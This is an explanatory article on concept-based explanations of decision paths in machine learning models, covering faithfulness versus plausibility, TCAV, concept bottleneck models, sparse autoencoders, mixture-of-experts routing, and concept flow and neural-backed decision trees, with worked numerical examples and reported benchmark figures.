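# Concept-Based Explanations from Decision Paths in Machine Learning Models

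## What a decision path, a concept and a faithful explanation are

Some machine learning models reach an output through a sequence of discrete choices. A decision path is the ordered list of choices that such a model makes on one input. A decision tree sends each case down one branch at every test. A mixture-of-experts language model sends each word, or piece of a word, through a few of its many sub-networks, layer after layer. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "pointed ears" in a photograph or "temporal expression" in a sentence. A concept-based explanation of a decision path labels the choices with concepts, so that someone who cannot read the raw numbers can follow how the input led to the output.

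Researchers became interested in concepts because they were dissatisfied with an older style of explanation, which marks the input features (often single pixels) that most influenced a prediction. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that these explanations may mean little to non-experts. A map of important pixels shows where the evidence is in an image without identifying what it is.

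### A loan decision

Consider a bank that decides on small loans with a tree of four tests:

- Test 1: do monthly debt payments exceed 40% of income? If yes, go to test 2; if no, go to test 4.
- Test 2: did the applicant start the current job less than 12 months ago? If yes, go to test 3; if no, approve.
- Test 3: do savings cover less than two monthly instalments of the new loan? If yes, refuse; if no, approve.
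- Test 4: did the applicant miss a payment in the last two years? If yes, refuse; if no, approve.

One applicant earns 2,400 a month and pays 1,080 of it, or 45%, on existing debts. She started her job seven months ago. The new loan would cost 600 a month, so her savings of 900 cover one and a half instalments. She also missed a credit-card payment last year. In raw conditions, her path is debt payments above 40% of income, less than 12 months in the job, and savings below two instalments, which leads to a refusal. The program never ran test 4, which is on the other side of the tree.

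A loan officer might restate this in concepts. Tests 1 and 3 both concern what the applicant could pay, from income or savings, so together they become "low capacity to repay". Test 2 becomes "insecure income". The explanation is now two short phrases and no longer includes the thresholds.

For any concept-based explanation of a decision path, we can ask whether the path shown was the one taken, whether the concept names describe the tests along it, and whether the path determined the output. An explanation can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

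Suppose a clerk writes the refusal letter from the file and gives "poor payment record" as the reason. The letter is wrong about the path, because her application never reached test 4, but most readers would believe it, and the name does fit that test well.

"Insecure income" has a different fault. Suppose the applicant is a nurse on a permanent contract who changed hospitals seven months ago. The path is correct, and the refusal depended on test 2, since she would have got the loan if she had been in the job longer. But her income is secure. The test measures only time in the job, which is narrower than what the name describes.

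For the last question, imagine that the bank runs a further rule after the tree and refuses every application from certain postcodes. If the nurse lives in one of them, her recorded path is accurate and its steps could be named accurately too, but the bank would have refused her whichever leaf she reached. The path doesn't show this, so someone has to make an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one part of the computation, and look at the output.

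Even without a postcode rule, interventions show something the path doesn't, which is whether changing a single step would change the outcome. If her savings rise to 1,200, the tree approves the loan. If her debt payments fall to 30% of income instead, the program moves to test 4, where the missed payment still leads to a refusal. Everyone who follows the whole path is refused, but changing only its first step makes no difference to her outcome. Advice to pay down her debts, which the phrase "low capacity to repay" invites, would therefore not have helped her.

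### Faithful and merely plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. People easily confuse it with plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to humans. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, like the clerk's letter, or faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a neat explanation beside it, might assume the explanation describes how the model actually reached the prediction.

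Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that people's opinions of an explanation are not evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users who see the explanation are not evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the highlighted content words, which look better, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

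Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from a check that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) frames this as a requirement of independence, in which researchers derive predictions from the explanation, intervene on the model, and compare the outcome with the predictions. A method fails if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, since that output cannot have been about that model. The result of such a check is usually a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to differ from the model on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers have only proxies for faithfulness,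 and that the results can change with the task and the model.

In medicine the two sides have separate names. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal validity" for whether the highlighted region of a tissue image influences the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. A heat map that highlights the edge of the slide has low causability, but it may accurately show that a badly trained model relies on that edge, which the hospital needs to know.

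### Concepts inside a network

The loan tree works on quantities that already have names, whereas a neural network computes in layers and represents the input between them only as a list of numbers, or vector. Language models handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the vector that represents one token between two layers is its hidden state. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole image or phrase, placed so that related things lie close together. CLIP, a widely used model with one encoder for images and one for text, puts both into the same space, so a program can measure how close a photograph is to the words "pointed ears".

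Researchers agree only loosely on what counts as a concept in such a space. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) say that a precise definition is hard and instead list three properties: examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, resemble one another, and matter to the prediction. Poeta and colleagues count four kinds of concept in the literature: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that the network forms, prototypes taken from training examples, and phrases from written descriptions of a class. When the concept comes from the network, naming it is a problem. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people groups of image segments found by their algorithm and asked for a one-word description. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym of it. That is good agreement for free naming, but many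 participants would have written a different explanation.

Two older ideas underlie most current methods. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which looks for a concept in a network that is already trained. To test for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations (the numbers a layer produces) at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$. For each zebra photograph $x$ the analyst computes

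$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activation and $h$ turns activations into the score for "zebra". A positive $S$ means that a tiny push towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive $S$: if 90 out of 100 qualify, it is 0.9.

Any random set of photographs also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs and kept only concepts whose scores differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras. They also trained networks on pictures with captions printed in them, then measured accuracy without the captions to estimate how much each network relied on them. The TCAV scores were consistent with these estimates. Fifty people who saw pixel-importance maps for the same kind of network picked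 the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

TCAV has two limits that matter for decision paths. First, people must supply the concepts, so TCAV misses any that nobody thought of, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out. Second, a high score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) give the example of a model that outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of its yes/no inputs are "yes". Someone who knows all but one of the inputs can still only guess the output.

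Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead built the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model has a part $g$ that turns the input into scores for a fixed set of named concepts, and a part $f$ that predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Their knee x-ray model scored ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and predicted the severity of arthritis from them. Their bird model scored 112 attributes and used them to predict which of 200 species a bird belonged to. When they trained both parts jointly, the x-ray model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on grades from 0 to 3), and the bird model had a somewhat higher one (19.9% of birds wrong against 17.5%). This method requires someone to label the concepts in the training data.

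The design makes interventions easy. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that score, and $f$ recomputes the grade. Replacing two concept scores with the true values cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

A concept score does not always measure the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues trained a version with very little weight on getting the concepts right, substituting the true concept values made its error slightly worse, so the score labelled "bone spur" was no longer a good measure of bone spurs. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept scores back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A related problem is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label that is not part of the concepts' meaning.

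Most large networks have no bottleneck, and reading concepts out of them afterwards is harder. When Koh and colleagues tried it on their ordinary x-ray network with linear classifiers, the average concept error was 0.68, against 0.53 in the bottleneck models. One likely reason is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent meaning. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use the now common remedy, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It maps a hidden state $x$ to a longer vector $z$, keeps only the $s$ largest entries, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

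$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc},\, s), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each entry of $z$ then corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, called an SAE feature, which often matches one recognisable pattern. Features are labelled only after training, when a person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "temporal expression" for passages full of dates and weekdays. The label is a guess from examples and can go beyond the evidence, as "insecure income" did.

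### Routers and experts

An ordinary, or dense, network uses all its parameters to process every input. A mixture-of-experts layer contains a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores each expert based on the token's hidden state and selects the few with the highest scores.

In a layer with four experts, suppose two process each token. For the token "Tuesday", the router computes scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.0, so only experts 1 and 3 process it. A softmax turns their scores into weights. The exponentials of 2.0 and 1.5 are 7.39 and 4.48, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.62 and 0.38. The layer's output is 0.62 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.38 times the output of expert 3.

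OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b follows the same procedure on a larger scale. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), it has 24 layers with 32 experts each and selects four per token. That allows 35,960 different selections in a single layer, too many to name individually. In the version of the procedure that Lasy and colleagues describe, the softmax runs over all the experts before the selection, so the same four scores would give weights of 0.53 and 0.32. This changes the weights but not which experts are selected, so a stored weight is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts selected for it across layers, and a routing record is the stored list of those experts.

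### Where paths come from

A path may be part of the model, or an analyst may add it later. The loan tree is the simplest example of a built-in path. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) build an image classifier as a tree with named concepts at its branching points, but its branches are soft, meaning that each has a probability. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf and picks the most likely leaf.

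A surrogate tree is one that an analyst fits to imitate another model. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. With a fidelity of 95%, the tree's output differs from the original model's for five applicants in a hundred. For the other 95 the outputs match, but the tree may reach them by a route that has no counterpart in the original model. In a dense network, an analyst can establish at which layers a concept is readable or influential and arrange the findings as a sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues found, for instance, that textures such as stripes influenced the zebra prediction in earlier layers. The analyst decides what counts as a step, because the network makes no discrete choice at those layers.

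| Origin of the path | What one step is | The model's own computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Built in as a tree | A test at a branching point | Yes. With soft branches, as in Wang and Paschke's model, a single reported path is only the likeliest of several |
| Built in as routing | The router's selection of experts in one layer | Yes, but only part of it: the experts' own calculations lie outside the path |
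| Imitated by a surrogate tree | A test in the imitating tree | No, an approximation; fidelity measures agreement in outputs only |
| Reconstructed from a dense network | A concept that an analyst finds at some layer | No, an approximation that depends on the analyst's choice of steps |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the model took this path. Two tokens can pass through the same experts with the same weights and still produce different outputs, because each expert computes with the token's own hidden state. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold built-in paths to the same tests as any other explanation. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on the others, provide a precedent. They are also part of the model's own computation, and researchers treated them as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

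## Building a classifier whose path runs through concepts

An ordinary image classifier has no tree of named concepts, so researchers have to build one. Wang and Paschke build their concept flow model in five steps: they arrange the classes in a hierarchy, name its branching points, give each branching point a small set of concepts, train weights that turn those concepts into branch probabilities, and read off the path to the winning class. The model uses CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged. An older design, the neural-backed decision tree, handles several of these steps differently. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) made one by turning the last layer of an existing image network into a tree.

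Both groups used standard labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of everyday things, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes at low resolution. Wang and Paschke also used UCF-101, which covers 101 human actions, and CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species.

### Grouping the classes

Wang and Paschke begin with the training photographs. CLIP turns each one into a vector, of 512 numbers in most of their experiments, and the average of all the cat vectors serves as the position of the class "cat". Ward clustering, a standard algorithm, then merges the classes from the bottom up. In each round it joins the two groups that are cheapest to join. For groups of $n_p$ and $n_q$ classes with centres $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, the cost is

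$$\Delta = \frac{n_p\, n_q}{n_p + n_q}\,\lVert \mu_p - \mu_q \rVert^2.$$

Suppose four classes lie on a line, with cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 6 and truck at 8. Joining cat and dog increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.5, and joining car and truck increases it by 2, so these merges come first. Joining the two pairs increases it by 42.25 and creates the root.

The full tree has one fewer internal node (branching point) than it has classes, so 200 bird species produce 199 internal nodes. If the designer has only a few hundred concepts to assign, most of those nodes would get one or two. Wang and Paschke therefore prune the tree by deleting the nodes with the smallest merge distances and attaching their children to the node above. In the example, deleting the cat–dog node leaves a root with three branches, which lead to cat, dog and a vehicle node.

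The main comparisons use trees pruned to four internal nodes, whatever the number of classes, which makes the paths coarse. A tree with 200 leaves has 203 branches, an average of about 51 per internal node, so a bird's path can end in a single choice among dozens of species.

Wan and colleagues instead built a hierarchy of classes by clustering the weight vectors in the last layer of an image network. This layer holds one vector for each class, and the network scores a class by multiplying its vector with the image's features. They did this rather than take a ready-made hierarchy from WordNet, a large database that arranges English nouns by meaning, because meaning is a poor guide to appearance. WordNet places "bird" nearer to "cat" than to "plane", but photographs of birds and planes both tend to show sky. On CIFAR-100 their tree reached 77.09% accuracy, against 74.08% for a tree built from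 WordNet. The method depends on a good network, however. When they clustered the weights of a less accurate network trained on CIFAR-10, frog, cat and aeroplane ended up in one group.

Wang and Paschke compared both sources of a hierarchy, and a random tree, while keeping the rest of their model the same. Clustering CLIP averages gave the best accuracy on four of the five datasets, including 85.44% on UCF-101, against 82.28% for clustered weights and 81.53% for a random tree. Clustered weights were slightly more accurate on the fifth dataset, of bird species. Using a random tree lowered accuracy by almost eleven points on TinyImageNet but by only 1.4 on CIFAR-10, so good accuracy on a small problem is weak evidence that the hierarchy makes sense.

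Each of these trees puts every class in only one place, so a penguin can't be under both "birds" and "swimming animals". Wang and Paschke acknowledge that some tasks have overlapping categories that don't fit a fixed tree.

### Naming the branches

Wang and Paschke name the branches by giving a language model the list of classes below each one and asking for short, mutually exclusive names. For CIFAR-10, the first two names are "Animal" and "Vehicle". They recommend that a person review the hierarchy in specialised domains.

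The classifier doesn't use the names of its nodes to make predictions. Swapping "Animal" for "Furniture" would leave every prediction the same, so high accuracy is no evidence that the names are right. Each name summarises the classes below its node, but the node may respond to something else in an image.

Wan and colleagues named the tree's nodes using WordNet after building the tree. A node with dog and cat below it gets the name of their closest shared ancestor, "mammal". This fails when the classes have something in common that isn't a kind of object. Pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats both appear in water, but WordNet has no suitable ancestor for either pair. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), a plainer account of the work, reports names for every node in the CIFAR-10 tree but for only some of the nodes in the tree for ImageNet,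 which has a thousand classes. A language model could produce "things found in water", but the name would still be a guess from a list of classes.

Wan and colleagues also tested the node names by checking which branch the model assigned to pictures of classes it had never seen, such as elephants. The node they had named "Animal vs. Vehicle" sent 80–95% of the new pictures down the correct branch. But the model classified 88% of seashore photographs as vehicles with blue backgrounds, mostly ships, although the photographs contained no vehicles. The name described the training classes well but didn't reflect that water alone could determine the branch.

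### Choosing concepts for each node

A neural-backed decision tree stops at the names. A concept flow model also has concepts at each node, and these do enter the calculation.

A language model generates the candidate concepts. For each class, it receives some training pictures, the class name, the names of the branches above the class, the neighbouring classes and the concepts already produced. It returns short phrases such as "pointed ears". A node's pool contains the phrases for all the classes below it. Wang and Paschke remove any phrase that contains a class name, since it would reveal the answer, and any that is nearly identical to an earlier one.

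CLIP's text encoder then turns each phrase into a vector. The concept's activation on a photograph is the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and the photograph's vector, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction.

Each node keeps only a few of its candidates. To choose them, Wang and Paschke fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the activations, with a Lasso penalty, which charges the regression for the absolute size of its weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful concepts to exactly zero. They add up the absolute weights of each remaining concept and keep the top $r$, where

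$$r = \alpha \times (\text{number of branches}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{equal share of the budget}),$$

with a minimum of one. On CIFAR-10 they had 60 concepts for four nodes, an equal share of 15, and set $\alpha$ to 0.6. By this formula a node with three branches gets 7.8, or about eight.

The Lasso step improves accuracy considerably. With it, the model reached 92.26% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.18% for the next best method, which greedily assembles a diverse and informative set, and 81.25% for a random choice from the same pool. Picking the phrases most similar to the pictures gave only 83.79%, and on the bird species it did worse than picking at random. Wang and Paschke attribute this to redundancy. A phrase like "feathers" would match every bird photograph, so it wouldn't help tell the species apart.

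The selection therefore favours concepts that separate the classes, whether or not they are visible in the picture. A phrase can be selected because its vector happens to lie in a direction useful for classification, regardless of what the words mean.

### From activations to a path

At node $v$, let $a_v(x)$ be the list of concept activations for photograph $x$. The node multiplies them by a matrix of trained weights $W_v$, which gives one score per branch, divides by a trained temperature $T_v$, and applies a softmax:

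$$p_{v \to j}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{a_v(x)\,W_v}{T_v}\right)_{\!j}.$$

Each class $l$ has one leaf. Its score is the product of the probabilities along the path $\pi(l)$ from the root, times a trained bias $b_l$ for that leaf:

$$s_l(x) = b_l \prod_{(v \to j)\, \in\, \pi(l)} p_{v \to j}(x).$$

The model outputs the class with the highest score.

Wang and Paschke give the example of a cat that passes through three nodes. At the first, "facial markings" and "fur texture" favour animals over vehicles. At the second, "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" favour domesticated animals over frogs, birds and deer. At the third, "sensory whiskers" and "rounded facial whisker pads" separate the cat from the dog and the horse. The numbers that follow are invented.

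Suppose that at the last node "sensory whiskers" has an activation of 0.28 and "rounded facial whisker pads" has 0.24. The weights of the two concepts are 10 and 8 for cat, 6 and 5 for dog, and 2 and 1 for horse. The score for cat is 0.28 × 10 + 0.24 × 8 = 4.72, and the scores for dog and horse are 2.88 and 0.80. With a temperature of 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 would halve the scores and make the probabilities more even, at 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09.

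Suppose the root assigns "animal" a probability of 0.98, the second node assigns "domesticated" 0.90, and the third assigns "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.13. The path to cat then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.75, and the path to dog has 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.11. With all biases equal to 1, the model outputs "cat". The explanation lists animal (98%), domesticated (90%) and cat (85%), along with the concepts that contributed most at each step.

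Training adjusts the weights, temperatures and biases to raise the score of the correct leaf. The loss that Wang and Paschke print would keep falling if the biases grew without limit, so anyone reimplementing the model has to normalise the scores or otherwise restrain the biases.

Every node takes the same CLIP vector as input, and none depends on another's output, so the model can compute all the branch probabilities at once and multiply them afterwards. The path is therefore not a sequence in time. Every photograph that the model labels "cat" gets the same three names, because the class has only one path. Only the probabilities and activations differ between these photographs, so an explanation that omits them adds only the label's place in the hierarchy.

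Wan and colleagues calculate branch probabilities from the network's class scores. They represent a branch by the average weight vector of the classes below it, so its score is the average of those classes' scores. If the network gives cat 6, dog 4, car 1 and truck 1, then "animal" scores 5 and "vehicle" scores 1. The softmax gives "animal" 0.98, and the next node gives "cat" 0.88. Multiplying these gives the path a probability of 0.86. For one photograph of a cat, they show the output as animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%). These steps are readable, but they don't show which features of the picture led to the "carnivore" classification.

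Averages like these work only if the network has been trained for them. Wan and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards a high path probability for the correct class. On TinyImageNet, one of their networks reached 45.51% as a tree without this term and 64.23% with it, about the same as the ordinary network's 64.13%. They also tried a loss that scores each branching decision separately, and accuracy fell to 61.12%. Wang and Paschke found a smaller drop, from 92.26% to 91.13% on CIFAR-10, when they added such a loss to their own.

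### When the winning leaf is off the greedy path

The greedy path takes the more probable branch at every node. It usually ends at the winning leaf, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose the root gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. The animal node gives cat and dog 0.5 each, and the vehicle node gives ship 0.9 and truck 0.1.

| Leaf | Calculation | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
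| Dog | 0.55 × 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Ship | 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Truck | 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.045 |

The greedy path goes to "animal" and ends at "cat" or "dog", but the model outputs "ship". An explanation that follows the greedy path would therefore end at a label the model did not output.

The explanation should report the path to the winning leaf, vehicle (45%) then ship (90%). It should include the 45% and note that the other branch, "animal", was more probable. Otherwise, a reader would assume that the model had identified a vehicle and then a ship.

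Even this path doesn't fully account for the output. Ship had the highest score partly because the animal node split its probability evenly. If that node had given cat 0.9, cat would have scored 0.495 and outscored ship, with no change on ship's path. So the concepts at the animal node helped decide the outcome but don't appear in the explanation. Wang and Paschke say the tree isolates a prediction from concepts outside its path. This is true of a class's own score but not of the comparison between classes. When the scores are close, the explanation should also show the runner-up's path.

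The leaf biases can cause the same mismatch. With a bias of 0.6, ship's score would fall to 0.243, below the scores of both animals. Anyone who stores paths needs to store the biases too, because the branch probabilities alone may point to the wrong class.

A designer could avoid the problem by making the model follow the greedy path. Wan and colleagues tested the greedy and product rules on their larger network. Both reached 97.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet the greedy rule reached 64.39% and the product rule 67.72%. If both TinyImageNet figures come from the same trained network, the two rules must have chosen different leaves for at least 3.3% of the pictures. Wan and colleagues prefer the product rule because the greedy rule cannot recover from a mistake at the root, even when the choice there was nearly even.

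### Trees that read a concept bottleneck

Someone who already has a concept bottleneck model can keep its concept scores and replace the part that predicts the label with a tree. One option is a soft decision tree of the kind that Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, fitted with the help of a trained neural network. They found that it generalised better than a tree learned directly from the training data. At node $i$ the probability of going right is

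$$p_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot c + \beta_i),$$

where $c$ is the list of inputs, $w_i$ and $\beta_i$ are trained, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morles (2024), in *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models*, placed such a tree behind a convolutional network that extracts concepts from images, so that $c$ became the list of concept scores.

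Every node in their tree receives all the concepts, as Wang and Paschke point out. With the 112 attributes in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, each test would be a weighted sum of 112 terms, and a path of four tests would involve 448 weights. An analyst can list the largest few weights at each node, but the rest still affect the result. In a concept flow model, the designer chooses which concepts each node receives before training, so the concepts left out of a node cannot affect its decision.

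Soft trees have an advantage in return, because their leaves hold probabilities for all the classes and several leaves can favour the same one. Pictures of a cat from the front and from behind could take different routes, so the reader could learn something about a picture from its route.

How the designer trains the two parts affects what the tests mean. Koh and colleagues describe a sequential method, which finishes training the concept part before the label part learns from its scores, and a joint method, in which errors in the label also change the concept scores. Joint training can make a score a less accurate measure of the concept it is named after, as happened in their x-ray model. Every test in the tree that uses that score would then also reflect the concept less accurately.

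An ordinary tree with hard branches is easier to read, because each test concerns a single concept. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) first build such a tree, then fit another tree for each group of cases it separates, using the predicted probabilities of the concepts on that group's path. The first tree assigns a new case to a group, and that group's tree gives the label. Unlike Wang and Paschke's method, theirs needs training data in which people have labelled the concepts.

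*Tree of Concepts* (2026) reverses the order for clinical data. It first fits a decision tree and uses the leaves as concepts, so each concept is a combination of tests, such as "over 65 and low blood pressure". A neural network then learns to predict the leaf, and a separate part predicts the label from the leaf probabilities. The concept definitions stay fixed when patients or hospitals change. But the network only estimates which leaf a patient belongs to, so the patient's measurements may fail one of the tests in the reported concept.

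*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) arranges the concepts themselves in a hierarchy and aims to recover concepts that form a connected path from the root. For a cat, the path could include "animal" and more specific concepts below it. This guards against explanations that list "vehicle" as one of the cat's concepts. Wang and Paschke saw a similar problem in a flat bottleneck model, which activated "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for their cat.

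### Accuracy, and what naming costs

Wang and Paschke compared their model with two flat models that also use CLIP, giving all three the same concept budget. PCBM takes its concepts from an existing database of general knowledge, and LaBo takes them from a language model. A linear probe, which classifies directly from the CLIP vector without concepts, shows how much accuracy is achievable. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, followed in brackets by the reported number of effective concepts, which is the average number used to predict a class.

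| Dataset | Budget | Concept flow model | LaBo | PCBM | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 91.59% (7) | 90.93% (58) | 91.15% (57) | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 72.29% (55) | 70.98% (184) | 68.98% (184) | 77.53% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 84.60% (46) | 84.62% (191) | n/a | 95.00% |
| CUB-200 | 400 | 65.68% (109) | 65.13% (358) | n/a | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 70.79% (92) | 69.86% (369) | 71.07% (362) | 75.25% |

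The tree is about as accurate as the flat models and uses far fewer concepts per class. Some of that reduction is built in, since a class's score can only use concepts on its own path. The allocation formula gives a single node on CIFAR-10 about seven or eight concepts, so the reported seven concepts per class looks more like the number at one node than the total along a three-node path.

A flat model can also use fewer concepts if the designer penalises it for using them. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke applied such a penalty to both kinds of model until each used five effective concepts. The tree kept an accuracy of 90.66%, while PCBM fell to 85.85%. With three concepts, the figures were 90.61% and 84.41%. This is better evidence for the tree than the bracketed figures in the table, because the same restriction applied to both models.

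Wang and Paschke removed the components one at a time to find out which one reduces accuracy. They used a different configuration for these runs, so the figures cannot be combined with those in the table above.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | UCF-101 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94.75% | 94.52% | 72.40% |
| Tree without concepts | 94.67% | 93.73% | 72.14% |
| Full concept flow model | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |
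| Full model without leaf biases | 91.72% | 81.72% | 64.84% |
| Full model without node temperatures | 91.82% | 84.65% | 62.62% |

In the version without concepts, each node uses the whole CLIP vector, so the model is roughly equivalent to a neural-backed decision tree. Its accuracy is less than a point below the linear probe's on all three datasets. The tree structure therefore reduces accuracy very little, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' results. Their trees came within 0.15 points of the original networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeded them on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, their tree reached 76.60%, against 77.23% for the network.

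The loss of accuracy comes from making the nodes decide through named concepts. Accuracy falls by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, 6.4 on the bird species and 8.3 on UCF-101, where the error rate more than doubles, from 6.3% to 14.6%. A designer who wants concepts at each step has to decide whether they are worth the extra errors. They may not be for sorting holiday photographs, but a hospital might accept a less accurate model if a doctor can question its steps.

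Part of this drop in accuracy comes from the limited number of concepts. A node without concepts uses all 512 numbers in the CLIP vector, while a node with 50 concepts uses only 50 similarities and loses any information they don't capture. Deeper trees with the same total number of concepts were less accurate because each node had fewer concepts and errors built up along the path.

Using more concepts narrows the accuracy gap with the linear probe, but it doesn't make the concept names more meaningful. On ImageNet, with a budget of 1,000 concepts, the concept flow model reached 72.88% accuracy, close to the linear probe's 73.03%. A flat model with 1,000 random dictionary phrases reached 72.82%, so a model of that size can be accurate even if its concept names are arbitrary.

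### Concepts that are not in the picture

The concepts at a node can be wrong even when the predicted class is right. Wang and Paschke show a photograph of a belted kingfisher that their model identifies correctly, but the activated concepts include "orange streaks", which the bird doesn't have. This error occurred even though they had included sample pictures in the prompts that produced the concepts.

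They suspect that CLIP is responsible. It learned to match whole images with whole captions, so a high similarity means that the picture and the phrase tend to go together. The calculation doesn't locate orange streaks on the bird. They suggest that models that link phrases to image regions might help.

Other examples suggest that this is common. A correctly classified picture of bowling activated "colored cue ball markings", a concept from billiards. For a painted bunting, the last step relied on two almost identical phrases about green wing feathers and none about the blue head and red breast, which a person would notice first. A picture of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk activated "child-sized cleaning tool" at the root, possibly because the lift's name contains the word "clean". Its final step had much better concepts, including "weight plates visible on barbell". All three paths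 had a probability above 98%, so a high path probability does not mean that the path's concepts are present in the image.

Someone reviewing an error can see at which step the model's confidence was low. For example, the model labelled a photograph of a parking meter "reel". At the second node, it assigned a probability of 69% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 31% to "Structures & Vehicles", while its confidence at the steps before and after was above 99%. The concepts listed at the second node, including "tactical utility belt" and "graduated fluid chamber", do little to explain the lower confidence there.

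## Recovering a concept path from a network already trained

Many people who need an explanation cannot rebuild the model. A hospital may have spent years validating its image classifier, and a concept flow model would be a new classifier with its own errors. The analyst then has to recover a path from the existing network, either by fitting a surrogate tree that predicts the network's outputs from concepts or by finding the parts that matter at each layer and linking them into a sequence.

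### Fitting a surrogate tree

The surrogate procedure has five steps:

1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Find concepts in those activations, either from labelled examples or by grouping similar activations.
3. Score every input on each concept.
4. Fit a shallow tree that predicts the network's output from the concept scores.
5. Measure the tree's fidelity on inputs kept out of the fitting.

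In step 4, the tree must be fitted to the network's outputs, not the true labels. Suppose the network labels some vans as buses. A tree fitted to the true labels would classify those vans as "van", so their paths would end at a label the network didn't give them. A tree fitted to the network's outputs can reproduce the mistake, and the analyst can see which concepts are associated with it.

Imitating a network with a tree goes back at least to TREPAN, a 1995 algorithm. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* that the early attempts worked only on tiny two-layer networks. Three later methods put concepts at the tree's nodes.

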